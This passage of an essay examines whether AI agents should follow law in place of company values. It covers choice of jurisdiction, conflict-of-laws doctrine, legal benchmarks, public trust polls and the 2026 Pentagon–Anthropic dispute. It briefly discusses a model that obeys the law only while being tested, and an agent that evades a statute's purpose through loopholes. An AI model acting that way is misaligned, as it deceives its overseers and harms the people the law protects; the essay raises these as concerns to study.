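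Kolt and colleagues say the law an AI system follows could depend on where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people affected by its actions are. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide.

Following the law of the user's location favours the landlord, since Texas lets him turn voucher holders away. Applicants in Buffalo lose the protection of their own state's law because the landlord lives elsewhere. The agent's conduct would also change as he travelled, so if he spent a week in Los Angeles, the agent would refuse his request until he flew home. The user's location is a better guide when a request mainly affects the user, as with a question about their own taxes.

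Developers would benefit if the law where they are based applied, because they could train a model for one legal system and use it everywhere. But people in New York cannot vote for California's legislature, so they would have little more say over the rules than they have over company values. A developer could also change the rules by moving its headquarters. Applying the law of the server's location would be worse still, because a company can move its computing work between data centres to save on electricity, and a landlord who asked the same question twice in one day could get different answers.

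Applying the law where the affected people live protects those who did not choose the agent, and their interests are the main reason for having a common standard. But the agent may not know who they are or where they live. One applicant for the Buffalo flat might live in New Jersey and another in Texas. Giving them different rights to the same home would be odd, so for housing, the property's location is a better test than the applicants'. An advertisement or a political image may affect people in every country where someone can see it.

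A cautious developer might instead apply the strictest rule found anywhere. This would protect voucher holders in Buffalo and reduce the developer's legal risk, but landlords in Texas would lose a choice their state allows them. Refusals would also rise quickly with the number of legal systems. Suppose each of fifty states has a 2% chance of banning some act, independently of the others. The chance that none bans it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the agent would refuse about 64% of the time. Real states copy each other's laws, so the true figure would be lower. If the developer applied the strictest rule worldwide, the most restrictive government could limit what everyone else's AI may do. A model in Texas, for example, would have to apply China's content measures.

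Following the strictest rule is not always possible, because two countries' laws can require opposite things. For example, an American court can order a company to hand over documents that a French statute forbids it to send abroad for use in foreign lawsuits.

The opposite approach is to follow only the rules that every legal system shares. This gives users the most freedom and avoids exporting one place's politics to another. But a single permissive state could then remove a protection everywhere, so Texas law would end the voucher rule for agents in New York. In the eviction data, only 43 of the 226 provisions have the same answer in every jurisdiction covered, and some of those shared answers may be that the law requires nothing. An agent limited to the common rules would also knowingly help people break local ones.

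Finally, users could select the law themselves, as companies often do in their contracts. This suits firms that negotiate on equal terms, but the landlord would choose Texas law without the applicant's agreement. Courts limit choice-of-law clauses for similar reasons. In the European Union, for example, a business that sells to consumers in their home country generally cannot use a choice of foreign law to deprive them of that country's mandatory protections.

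### How courts choose between laws

Kolt and colleagues suggest using *conflict of laws*, the established rules courts use to decide which country's or state's law governs a dispute. If an agent followed the law a court would apply, its developer would not have to invent a method for choosing one, although courts also disagree about which method to use.

For a long time most American courts applied the law of the place where a particular event had happened, such as an injury or the signing of a contract. In *Alabama Great Southern Railroad v. Carroll* (1892), railway workers in Alabama failed to notice a faulty link between two freight cars. The link broke in Mississippi and injured a brakeman. He and the railway were both from Alabama, and an Alabama statute would have let him claim damages. But Alabama's highest court applied Mississippi law because the injury had happened there, and he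 got nothing.

The law professor Brainerd Currie attacked this approach in essays he collected in a 1963 book. He thought a court should ask what each state's law was for, and whether that purpose gave the state an interest in the case. Mississippi's rule protected employers from claims, but Mississippi had little reason to protect an Alabama railway from an Alabama worker. Alabama had good reason to compensate its own worker. Because only Alabama had a real interest, Currie called this a *false conflict* and would have applied Alabama law.

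Currie's method and the rule of place both lead to New York law in the voucher example. The flat is in New York, and New York has an interest in keeping homes there open to voucher holders. The Texas statute limits what Texan cities and counties may do, so Texas seems to have no interest in who rents a flat in Buffalo.

When both states have a real interest, Currie thought a court should usually apply the law of its own state, since judges have no authority to weigh one legislature's policy against another's. The result therefore depends on where someone sues. This is a problem for AI agents, which do not sit in a particular state as courts do. A developer would have to guess where a lawsuit might begin, or choose a state for the agent.

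Critics say Currie's approach favours local residents and makes results hard to predict. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer argued that courts often cannot discover a legislature's interest in cases that cross borders, because legislators rarely thought about such cases. States still take different approaches. Alabama and Virginia use the rule of place for injuries. Many others ask which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, while California compares how much each state's policy would be harmed if the court did not apply that state's law.

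The law therefore has no single neutral rule for choosing between laws. A developer that adopted Currie's method would take a side in a dispute among lawyers and would need a reason for preferring that method. The disagreement matters less when the main methods lead to the same answer, as in a case like the flat in Buffalo. An agent could act on that answer, and ask a person to decide when the methods differ.

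### Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo

Speech on the internet is much harder to assign to one jurisdiction than a flat is. In 2000 a French anti-racism group and a French Jewish students' group sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. French criminal law generally forbids displaying such objects in public. Yahoo ran the site from the United States, where the First Amendment protects people who display them.

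In May 2000 Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching the auctions. Yahoo objected that it could not reliably tell where its visitors were. The court asked three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French visitors from their internet addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked people their nationality. Gomez noted that Yahoo already showed advertisements in French to visitors from France. In November he gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

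In January 2001 Yahoo banned most Nazi items from its auctions, though it denied that the French case was the reason. It also asked a federal court in California to declare that the French orders could not be enforced in the United States. The judge agreed, citing the First Amendment. But in 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. Three of the six thought the court had no power over the French groups, and the other three thought the dispute was not ready for a decision.

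The methods of choosing a law give opposite results here. Yahoo and its servers were in the United States, while the users whom the French groups wanted to protect were in France. Currie would have said that both countries had a real interest, and would have expected each court to favour its own law. Yahoo's ban had the same effect as following the strictest rule, so American collectors lost access to auctions that were lawful where they lived.

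An AI company has better tools for locating its users than Yahoo had in 2000. A model can refuse to write a public auction listing for an SS dagger for someone in Paris, but write one for someone in Houston. If the Houston listing appears on a site that people in France can read, however, the user's location is not enough to decide whether to help. The model would also have to consider the readers, and it may have no information about who they will be.

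### Legal pluralism and local norms

Cases like this support an objection to law-following AI from legal pluralism, the existence of several legal orders that may all claim to govern the same conduct. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that treating law as a stable stand-in for society's values ignores this complexity and the possibility that legal regimes conflict. According to the paper, O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, that laws may not account for AI that operates across borders.

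Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. An agent trained to follow the wording may look for the nearest action that the wording does not forbid. For example, an agent told to obey the law of the user's location might advise a landlord in New York to let a colleague in Texas make the request. To see why this is wrong, the agent would have to understand the rule's purpose. According to Hernandez Delgado, that requires the moral and social judgement that law was supposed to make unnecessary.

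This is a good reason not to expect law to remove all disputes about values, though it may overstate the difficulty. Courts have long experience of interpreting the purposes of statutes, and a developer can look at their decisions, but it has no such record for a phrase like "uphold fairness". Hernandez Delgado's other main criticism is that a model may obey the law only while it is being tested. That danger is real, but it applies just as much to a model trained on company values, so it is no reason to prefer company values to law.

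Boeglin treats variation between places as an advantage. Some countries have begun building their own AI systems because they doubt that American ones will reflect their values, a concern he notes European democracies share with authoritarian governments. Developers could respond by training models differently for each place, according to its law or culture. A landlord in Texas and a tenant in New York would then each get the rule their own state adopted, without anyone having to impose a single set of values on both.

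Following the law of the place answers the complaint that laws differ, but it gives up the idea of law as one standard for everyone. People would share a method instead, and they would still need to agree on which place's law to follow. Boeglin observes that different legal systems may resolve a moral dilemma differently, but each must eventually give an answer. That is enough when only one place is involved, as when a Texan rents out a flat in Texas. In the Yahoo case, however, the French and American answers conflicted.

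Some countries accept discrimination by race, religion, sex or gender, and Boeglin is concerned about AI absorbing those values. Inheritance is a fairly mild example. Under Egyptian law, a Muslim daughter generally inherits half as much as her brother. If a family in Cairo asks an agent to divide 90,000 pounds between one son and one daughter who are the only heirs, an agent that follows local law will give him 60,000 and her 30,000. A developer that thinks this unjust could train the agent to decline, but it would be relying on its own values. Boeglin still thinks the ability to adapt to local values is useful, because the alternative is to apply one framework everywhere.

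### Can models tell which law applies?

A method for choosing which law applies is only useful if AI systems can carry it out. They need to notice that the place matters, find out which place is relevant and then apply its law correctly. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) studied how models answer when a prompt doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination, and gave them to seven models from American and Chinese developers, in English and in Chinese, under three sets of instructions. Annotators then recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

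When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts used American rules, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. All seven models leaned towards the country associated with the language. With no added instructions, the models were less likely to settle on one country's rules in English. About 70% of the American models' English answers compared several countries or stayed general, and 29% used American rules. In Chinese, 43% of the American models' answers used Chinese rules.

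A landlord in New York who writes to his agent in Chinese might therefore get advice based on Chinese law. The risk may be smaller in practice than these figures suggest, because the prompts were bare phrases and real users often mention where they are. The study also compared only two languages and did not measure whether users acted on the wrong advice. Even so, language is a poor guide to which law applies, and Kolt and colleagues do not list it as an option.

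Models answer legal questions much better when they are told which place's law applies. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests them on the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Chinese law may make the contract depend on a guardian's approval, California law may let the teenager cancel it, and German law may require a parent's consent before or after the purchase. The benchmark has 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues, in three formats. The model answers for one named place, picks the correct set of answers for all three, or matches each place to its own answer from a pool of candidates.

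| Model | One named place | Correct set for all three | Matching each place to its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can identify the possible legal answers without reliably matching each one to the right place. Claude Opus 4.8 got twice as many of the matching questions right as GPT-5.6.

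Both the high and the low scores may be misleading. Before lawyers reviewed the questions, the researchers kept only those for which three AI models agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources. This probably removed many hard questions and raised the scores for a single named place. But two of those three models were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it is strange that their successors failed more than half of the matching questions. Some of those failures may come from how the test presented or marked the task. The models were also much worse at citing law than at answering the questions. On questions about one named place, GPT-5.6 scored only 60 out of 100 for citing the right sources.

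Local housing law may be harder for models than these national and state rules. *Place Matters* (2025) reports how often three models produced false information when answering legal questions tied to particular places. Of the four subjects, housing had the highest average rate, at 65%, compared with 44% for employment. The three models named the same law as most relevant only about 40% of the time. These models are at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

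A model can also score well without knowing how laws differ from place to place. If 40 of 48 jurisdictions answer "no" to a question, a model that always says "no" is right 83% of the time without knowing anything about them. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses a measure that avoids this. It checks whether the model rates "yes" as more likely for places where "yes" is the correct answer than for places where the correct answer to the same question is "no". A model that ignores the place scores exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

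An agent may need to know the city or county as well as the state. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), which describes a searchable collection of American city and county ordinances, warns that finding a local rule does not establish that it governs a particular case. State law may override it, as Texas law did with Austin's 2014 voucher ordinance. An agent that followed that ordinance today would refuse a request that Texas law allows.

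An agent may also know the law and still break it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break European Union law while carrying out ordinary requests, by checking the actions they take with software tools. Giving an agent the text of the relevant regulation helped but did not guarantee compliance. The test covers only EU law, so the agents did not have to work out whose law applied.

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location when it matters and the user hasn't given it, or state at the start which place's rules it is assuming. Too many questions would annoy users, but a landlord can easily say where his flat is. He could lie, but an agent that handles the applications could check, because they should include the flat's address.

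## Whether law is harder to dispute than company values

Even when an agent has found the right state and statute, the landlord may reject what the statute requires. According to step 4 of the argument from neutral ground, he is less likely to reject it than a rule written by the agent's developer.

A rule can be "contestable" in two senses. It is *disputable* if the people it applies to are likely to reject it, and *challengeable* if they can correct it through a recognised procedure such as an appeal, a lawsuit or an election. The argument for law as a neutral reference point depends on law being less disputable than company values. But law's defenders also praise it for being more challengeable. Nay, for example, points out that courts test it and legislatures revise it.

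### Accepting a rule because it can change

A landlord who loses a vote on housing vouchers can campaign for repeal, or sue if he thinks the statute is unconstitutional. He may accept the statute for now because he has these options. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed Chicago residents in the 1980s about their dealings with police and courts, found that people accepted unfavourable decisions more readily when they thought the procedure was fair. If that is true of statutes as well, people may accept law more readily than company values partly because they have more ways to challenge it.

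A user who dislikes a developer's rule can complain or switch to another model, but the developer doesn't have to listen. Google responded to the anger over Gemini within days, much faster than a legislature usually amends a statute, but it did so because of bad publicity. A single user with an unusual complaint could not have counted on the same response.

People don't always accept a rule more readily because they can challenge it. Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, although users have no way to appeal. Voucher statutes are open to every kind of legal challenge, and people still dispute them. The chance to overturn a rule can even encourage people to reject it. Landlords who lost in Austin's city council went to court, and the state legislature then took their side. They had little reason to accept an ordinance they had a good chance of defeating.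 Law can still achieve settlement in such a case if people follow the rule while they challenge it.

The voting experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues is another reason for caution. Students who had voted against the fine were at first no more cooperative when their group had chosen it than when a computer had. But they had no later vote, so the experiment did not test whether a chance to reverse the result makes losers more willing to comply.

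Companies can also make their rules easier to challenge. Meta set up an Oversight Board that hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and an AI developer could set up a similar board to hear appeals against refusals. Users would still have no vote on the rules the board applied, and the company could decide how much power to give it.

### How much people trust lawmakers and technology companies

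If people trusted legislatures and courts much more than technology companies, that would support the claim that they are less likely to reject law than company values. In June 2026, Gallup asked 1,001 American adults how much confidence they had in various institutions. The table gives the share who answered "a great deal" or "quite a lot" (*June Wave 1*, 2026). The party figures are sums of two rounded percentages.

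| Institution | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 27% | 52% | 12% |
| Large technology companies | 20% | 29% | 13% |
| Criminal justice system | 17% | 22% | 13% |
| Congress | 9% | 14% | 4% |

Americans had less than half as much confidence in Congress as in large technology companies. They had more confidence in the Supreme Court than in the companies overall, but Democrats trusted the two about equally. The Court's standing may still be falling. According to Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026), a separate Gallup poll in July found that 33% of Americans approved of the Court's performance, a record low.

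Technology companies have lost trust as well. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that the share of people with very little or no confidence in technology companies rose from 32% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. It also concludes that Americans' confidence in institutions now varies with who holds political power. This counts against the idea that losers accept the law because they can win next time. Democrats can still hope to win the next election, but very few of them have confidence in the Court or Congress.

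These polls are only indirect evidence about whether people accept rules. Someone who despises Congress may still regard federal tax law as binding. Gallup did not ask who should write the rules for AI, or about state legislatures, which decide most questions about vouchers. But the figures count against one simple defence of step 4, that people trust lawmakers more than the makers of AI. A defender has to argue instead that people accept laws even when they distrust the lawmakers.

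### The slant that users perceive

There is better evidence that people dispute what companies' models produce. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 language models and asked Americans to judge the answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers head to head without knowing which models had produced them. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

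Respondents rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, about a year after Gemini's pictures caused the best-known scandal over political bias. Google's reputation may have lagged behind its models, or the pictures may have been a poor guide to how Gemini answered written questions.

The researchers hid the models' names, so respondents were reacting to the answers, and distrust of particular companies can't explain the differences between the models. This supports step 2 of the argument, that people will dispute a standard chosen by a company, but fits less well with the idea that they object mainly because of who chose it.

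The researchers also found that when they instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant and reported being more satisfied with the answers. Republicans' perceptions changed the most. A developer could therefore make its models less open to dispute by changing its own instructions, without relying on law.

The study is limited evidence for step 4 because it measured how people saw answers to political questions, not whether they would accept a refusal. It also didn't ask them to rate legal rules for comparison. They might well have found voucher statutes slanted too, since each statute favours one side.

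In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall observes that technology executives are in effect left to choose the ideological direction of their models. He can imagine this producing healthy competition among models with different political views, or media controlled by billionaires. Competition would let users leave a model they disliked, though the voucher holder could not. This might reduce users' complaints, but it would not give them any formal power to challenge the model's rules.

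### Huang's driverless car

An experiment can show whether people judge a machine's conduct differently when they know what the law requires. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, asked 952 American adults about a driverless car controlled by an AI called Charlie. A tree falls into the road and the car swerves to avoid it, which puts the car on course to hit two cyclists. Charlie can carry on and seriously injure both, or swerve into a ditch and seriously injure the car's only passenger.

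Huang told one group that the law required the car to put its own passengers first, another that the law required it to minimise casualties without favouring its passengers, and a third that the law did not address the situation. Everyone then read that Charlie had chosen the ditch, and judged whether his choice was morally prohibited, permissible or required.

| What people read about the law | Prohibited | Permissible | Required |
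|---|---|---|---|
| It protects passengers first | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| It minimises casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| It is silent | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

People were 14 percentage points more likely to call the sacrifice morally required when the car legally had to minimise casualties than when it legally had to protect its passengers. They were also 7 points less likely to call it prohibited. Both differences were statistically significant. Huang suggests several possible reasons, including that some people may take moral guidance from the law and others may think there is a duty to obey it. His experiment was not designed to distinguish between these reasons.

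The results help a defender of step 4, but only to a limited extent, because most people in the experiment were apparently still willing to approve of a machine breaking the law. Charlie broke the law in the version that put passengers first, and about 84% of people who read that version thought its choice was permissible or required, compared with about 92% when the law didn't address the choice.

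The effect also doesn't depend on the law being neutral. Huang made up two opposite laws, and each moved opinion in its own direction. He points out that this could create a feedback loop, in which a legislature's first choice changes people's moral views, which then increase support for the law. A voucher statute might therefore become less disputable over time, whichever side it favoured. But a statute may do less to change the minds of landlords and tenants, who have argued about vouchers for years, whereas most people haven't already taken sides on driverless cars and ditches.

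No group read that the car's manufacturer had a published policy, so it is impossible to know whether law has a special influence or whether any official rule would have worked. Huang also acknowledges that some people may have guessed what he hoped to find, because a question just before the moral judgement checked whether they remembered the law.

After the main question, Huang asked who should bear some moral responsibility for Charlie's choice, and people could name more than one party. Two-thirds named the company that created Charlie, 43% named the lawmakers, 32% the car's owner and 11% Charlie itself. These figures combine all three groups, so they don't show whether fewer people held the company responsible when its car had obeyed the law. They do suggest that a developer can't rely on the law to free it from blame for what its AI does.

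### Refusals on legal grounds

Huang's results don't test Boeglin's suggestion that users accept a refusal more readily when it is based on law. Boeglin cites them only for the point that an act's legality affects whether the public thinks it is moral. Huang's subjects judged an accident that happened to someone else, whereas a refused user has just failed to get something they wanted.

A direct test would be fairly simple. In a state that bans voucher screening, researchers could have an agent refuse the same screening request from different landlords and vary only the explanation. Some landlords would read that state law forbids the screening, some that the developer's policy forbids it, and some that it is unfair to poor tenants. The researchers could then record which landlords complained, reworded the request or moved to another agent.

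Boeglin's guess is plausible because citing a law can protect the user, even if the user has little respect for the law. A landlord who turns away voucher holders in New York risks a lawsuit, so an agent that mentions the statute is also protecting him. A refusal based on the developer's idea of fairness doesn't give him that protection. If this explains the difference, the difference would mostly disappear for laws that officials rarely enforce.

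Citing a law also carries a risk for the developer. The landlord can look up the statute, and if he finds that it exempts him, he may be angrier than if the agent had called his request unfair. It therefore matters how often people and models agree on what a law means.

### Do lawyers agree about what the law means?

Boeglin believes lawyers agree about what is legal much more than people in general agree about what is ethical. As indirect support, he cites federal court statistics showing that US appeals courts affirmed more than 90% of the district court decisions they reviewed. At first sight, this means a second set of judges nearly always reached the same answer as the first.

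But appeals judges often affirm decisions they would not have made themselves. Suppose a trial judge finds that a landlord rejected an applicant because of her voucher and not, as he claims, because of her poor references. An appeals court will normally overturn this finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong. It gives trial judges similar freedom over many decisions about how to run a case. It decides questions of law afresh, but may still affirm if a legal mistake did not affect the result.

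The cases that reach an appeals court are also an unusual sample. Some people appeal with almost no chance of winning because they have little to lose, as when a prisoner faces a long sentence. These appeals raise the affirmance rate without showing that judges agree on difficult questions, so a rate above 90% is compatible with a great deal of disagreement. Suppose that 80 of 100 appeals are hopeless or concern matters on which the court defers to the trial judge, and the court affirms the decision in 78 of them. The other 20 raise an open question of law, and the court affirms the decision in 13. The overall rate is 91%, although the judges disagreed on more than a third of the open questions.

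Selection can also make lawyers look less united than they are, because people usually comply or settle without going to court when the law is clear. For example, any competent lawyer would tell a New York landlord that he may not put up a "no vouchers" sign on a block of fifty flats, so no court has to decide the question. Counting such cases would show much more agreement than counting appeals alone. Boeglin may therefore be right about legal consensus, even though the affirmance rate is poor evidence for it.

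A better test would give lawyers the same facts and ask each of them independently whether the conduct was legal. It would also ask a comparable group whether the conduct was ethical. People agree about many ethical questions too, so researchers would need both rates of agreement to tell how large law's advantage is.

### Models that give different answers

An agent has to interpret the law without waiting for a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading models could already reason about laws "with some reliability", and expected future agents to consult lawyers in hard cases. Several legal scholars have tested how models handle such cases.

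In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) re-examined a Florida divorce case that Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had used to show that models could help interpret contracts. Under the couple's prenuptial agreement, the marriage lasted until one of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

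Arbel and Hoffman found that an OpenAI model gave "second" more than 100 times the probability of "first" as the next word in its answer. When Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the test on a later version of the model, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". Small changes in wording could also reverse the later model's result. "First" was more likely when the answer began with "the … filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" when it began with "the date of the … filing".

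Turning the problem into a multiple-choice question did not help. GPT-3.5 chose option A 91% of the time whether A was the first filing or the second, and Claude 3 Sonnet did much the same. GPT-4 Turbo was less sensitive to the order, but its answers changed with the couple's names. It immediately chose the second filing 18% of the time when Jennie filed for divorce and Mark had to pay, and 49% of the time when the researchers swapped the names.

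Their result for Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, is more encouraging. Opus chose the second filing in both orders, with a probability of at least 90%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about 2026 systems. Current models' high scores on parts of CrossLex don't show that they would be consistent about an ambiguous clause, because its makers kept only questions on which several models agreed.

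Other researchers have reported similar problems. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing a question's format could greatly change models' interpretations, and that their answers matched human judgements only weakly or moderately. Boeglin, who is more optimistic about models' legal abilities, acknowledges a 2025 paper by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi documenting inconsistency when AI systems act as judges.

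In the landlord's case, inconsistent answers would undermine the main attraction of a legal standard. Suppose he spends only weekends in his two-family house but claims New York's exemption for owners who live in theirs. If an agent's answer depended on how he described this, he could reword his request until the agent agreed to help. A voucher holder could then fairly complain that his wording had decided her case.

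The developer could prevent this by fixing one model and one way of asking the question. Grimmelmann and colleagues warn that this makes the answers repeatable without making them right, and that each arbitrary choice gives people another reason to doubt that the model is measuring what the words mean. Critics could also dispute the developer's choice just as they dispute company values.

Boeglin replies that an agent needs less legal skill than a judge because it uses the law only to guide its own conduct, not to decide disputes that bind other people. The distinction is fair in principle, but an agent that wrongly concludes that the landlord is exempt may reject a voucher holder who never learns why. He can't appeal the agent's reading of the statute as he could appeal a court ruling, and unless the developer provides a way to complain, he can challenge only the statute itself.

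A more cautious agent could ask for help when it is unsure. In a procedure that Cullen O'Keefe sketched in 2022, which Boeglin quotes, the agent refuses if an act is clearly illegal. If the act may be illegal, the agent gives a human or AI adviser all the relevant facts, gets an opinion on the likely legal consequences and weighs these against the benefit to its user. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that the landlord would have to pay a $5,000 penalty. The expected cost is $1,500, so the agent would go ahead if the screening were worth $2,000 to the landlord. A tenants' union would surely object that this calculation leaves out the harm to the applicant.

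### When the law gives no answer

People who disagree about what a law means are at least arguing about a text that everyone can read. But the law often doesn't settle which of several lawful acts an agent should choose, and each of Boeglin's three ways to proceed in such cases gives people something new to dispute.

The agent could infer more from the law than the law expressly requires. Boeglin draws on a distinction between *conduct rules*, which guide the public, and *decision rules*, which tell officials when to act. Virginia's exemption for small owners could be either. The legislature may have thought small owners were entitled to turn voucher holders away, or it may have thought they should not, but did not want officials to spend time pursuing them. An agent that took the second view would refuse to help an exempt owner turn voucher holders away.

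Boeglin also mentions the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that an ideal judge could find the moral principles that best explain the law as a whole. In Texas such a judge would face conflicting clues. The legislature overrode Austin's voucher ordinance, which suggests it valued landlords' freedom to choose. But it also let cities protect veterans who use vouchers, which suggests it saw something wrong in turning away at least some voucher holders. A developer would have to decide how its agent should weigh these clues.

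The agent could apply an ethical theory instead. A utilitarian agent would weigh how much the voucher holder would benefit from the home against the burden on the landlord, while an agent that prioritized property rights would let the landlord choose. Boeglin doesn't recommend a theory and observes that none is universally accepted.

Boeglin's last option is to leave the question to the agent's principal. He thinks the gaps in the law would be much more worrying if AI systems acted independently, but he expects most of them to act for someone. Human agents such as lawyers and trustees often let their clients decide ethical questions that the law leaves open. This option would satisfy the landlord if he is the principal, but the voucher holder can still object, and she has less say than anyone else involved. If the principal is a property website that provides the agent to thousands of landlords,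 both the landlord and the voucher holder may object.

Sometimes the agent has no time to ask anyone. In Huang's experiment, Charlie had to choose between the ditch and the cyclists even in the version where no law covered the choice. Its designers had to decide in advance how it would choose, either directly or through its training. People who read that version still disagreed about the choice.

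Boeglin sees a benefit in having the law settle as much as it can, since developers could then concentrate on the questions that remain. One of his examples is hate speech, which is generally lawful in the United States but which many developers don't want their models to write. But many of the best-known complaints about company values, including those about Gemini, concern questions the law leaves open. American law lets people take either side on political questions like the ones Westwood and his colleagues asked the models, so an agent that obeyed every statute could still give answers that users of both parties found slanted.

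## Appeals to law and neutrality that favour one side

Texas lets landlords turn away tenants who use housing vouchers, so a landlord there has an obvious reason to argue that AI agents should never refuse a lawful request. He may add that this standard is neutral because it keeps everyone's personal values out. A tenants' union will suspect that he calls the standard neutral but picked it because it favours his side.

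Almost anyone who proposes a standard can be accused of self-interest, because they usually gain something from it. For example, a tenants' union in California that wants AI agents to obey state housing law would benefit if they did. Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to look at how people behave when the standard stops helping them.

One test, a *change of office*, is whether the speaker would accept the standard if their opponents held power. The landlord should ask himself whether he would still defer to the law if a new majority in Texas passed a voucher statute. People can promise this without meaning it, so their conduct under an earlier government is better evidence than their word.

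The other test is whether the speaker accepts an *unwelcome result* by applying the standard in cases where it already goes against what he wants. If the landlord also owns a flat in Buffalo, New York's statute forbids him to reject voucher holders there. If he looks for an agent that will screen them out anyway, he wanted permission to screen and was never committed to following the law.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

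In 2026 the US military and Anthropic fought over whether lawfulness should be the only limit on what the military does with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

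In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. If he refused, the department would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an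 hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

The Pentagon demanded a contract clause making law the only limit, while Anthropic treated law as a minimum to which it could add its own limits.

### The best case for each side

The Pentagon can argue that voters choose the president and Congress, while nobody elected Amodei. If a software company may forbid a lawful military operation, its executives have some control over national defence without answering to the public. Other suppliers could claim the same right, and commanders would have to follow different private rules for each product.

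A contract that excludes "mass surveillance" also creates a practical problem, because someone must decide how much surveillance counts as mass surveillance, possibly in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, but even an occasional phone call could be a serious burden in wartime. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, puts the Pentagon's case in moderate terms for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping a mission-critical role while reserving control over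 lawful uses.

Anthropic's case on weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei said Claude could not yet do this work safely, given how grave a mistake would be. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about where its product fails, and it can state those limits without trying to control military operations, as an aircraft maker does when it publishes a maximum speed. Anthropic had imposed both exclusions from the start, and while they were in force the department had given it a top-secret clearance and praised its work. If the department no longer liked the terms, it could buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

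Amodei argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. An AI system could use such data to study everyone's movements, not just the few people an analyst has time for, and no legislature ever debated that power and decided to grant it.

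An old surveillance statute is more likely to be neutral in origin, but the legislature that wrote it is less likely to have considered what AI can do. An AI that refuses nothing lawful would treat the legislature's silence about those capabilities as permission, which is a problem for the argument from neutral ground.

The Pentagon could reply that Congress should fill such gaps, and that Anthropic was filling them with its own values. This is partly true, because the case against mass surveillance, unlike the case against autonomous weapons, would not weaken as Claude became more reliable. Anthropic also told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

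### Two designations and two courts

The department issued formal designations on 3 March under two statutes. Challenges to the designations go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

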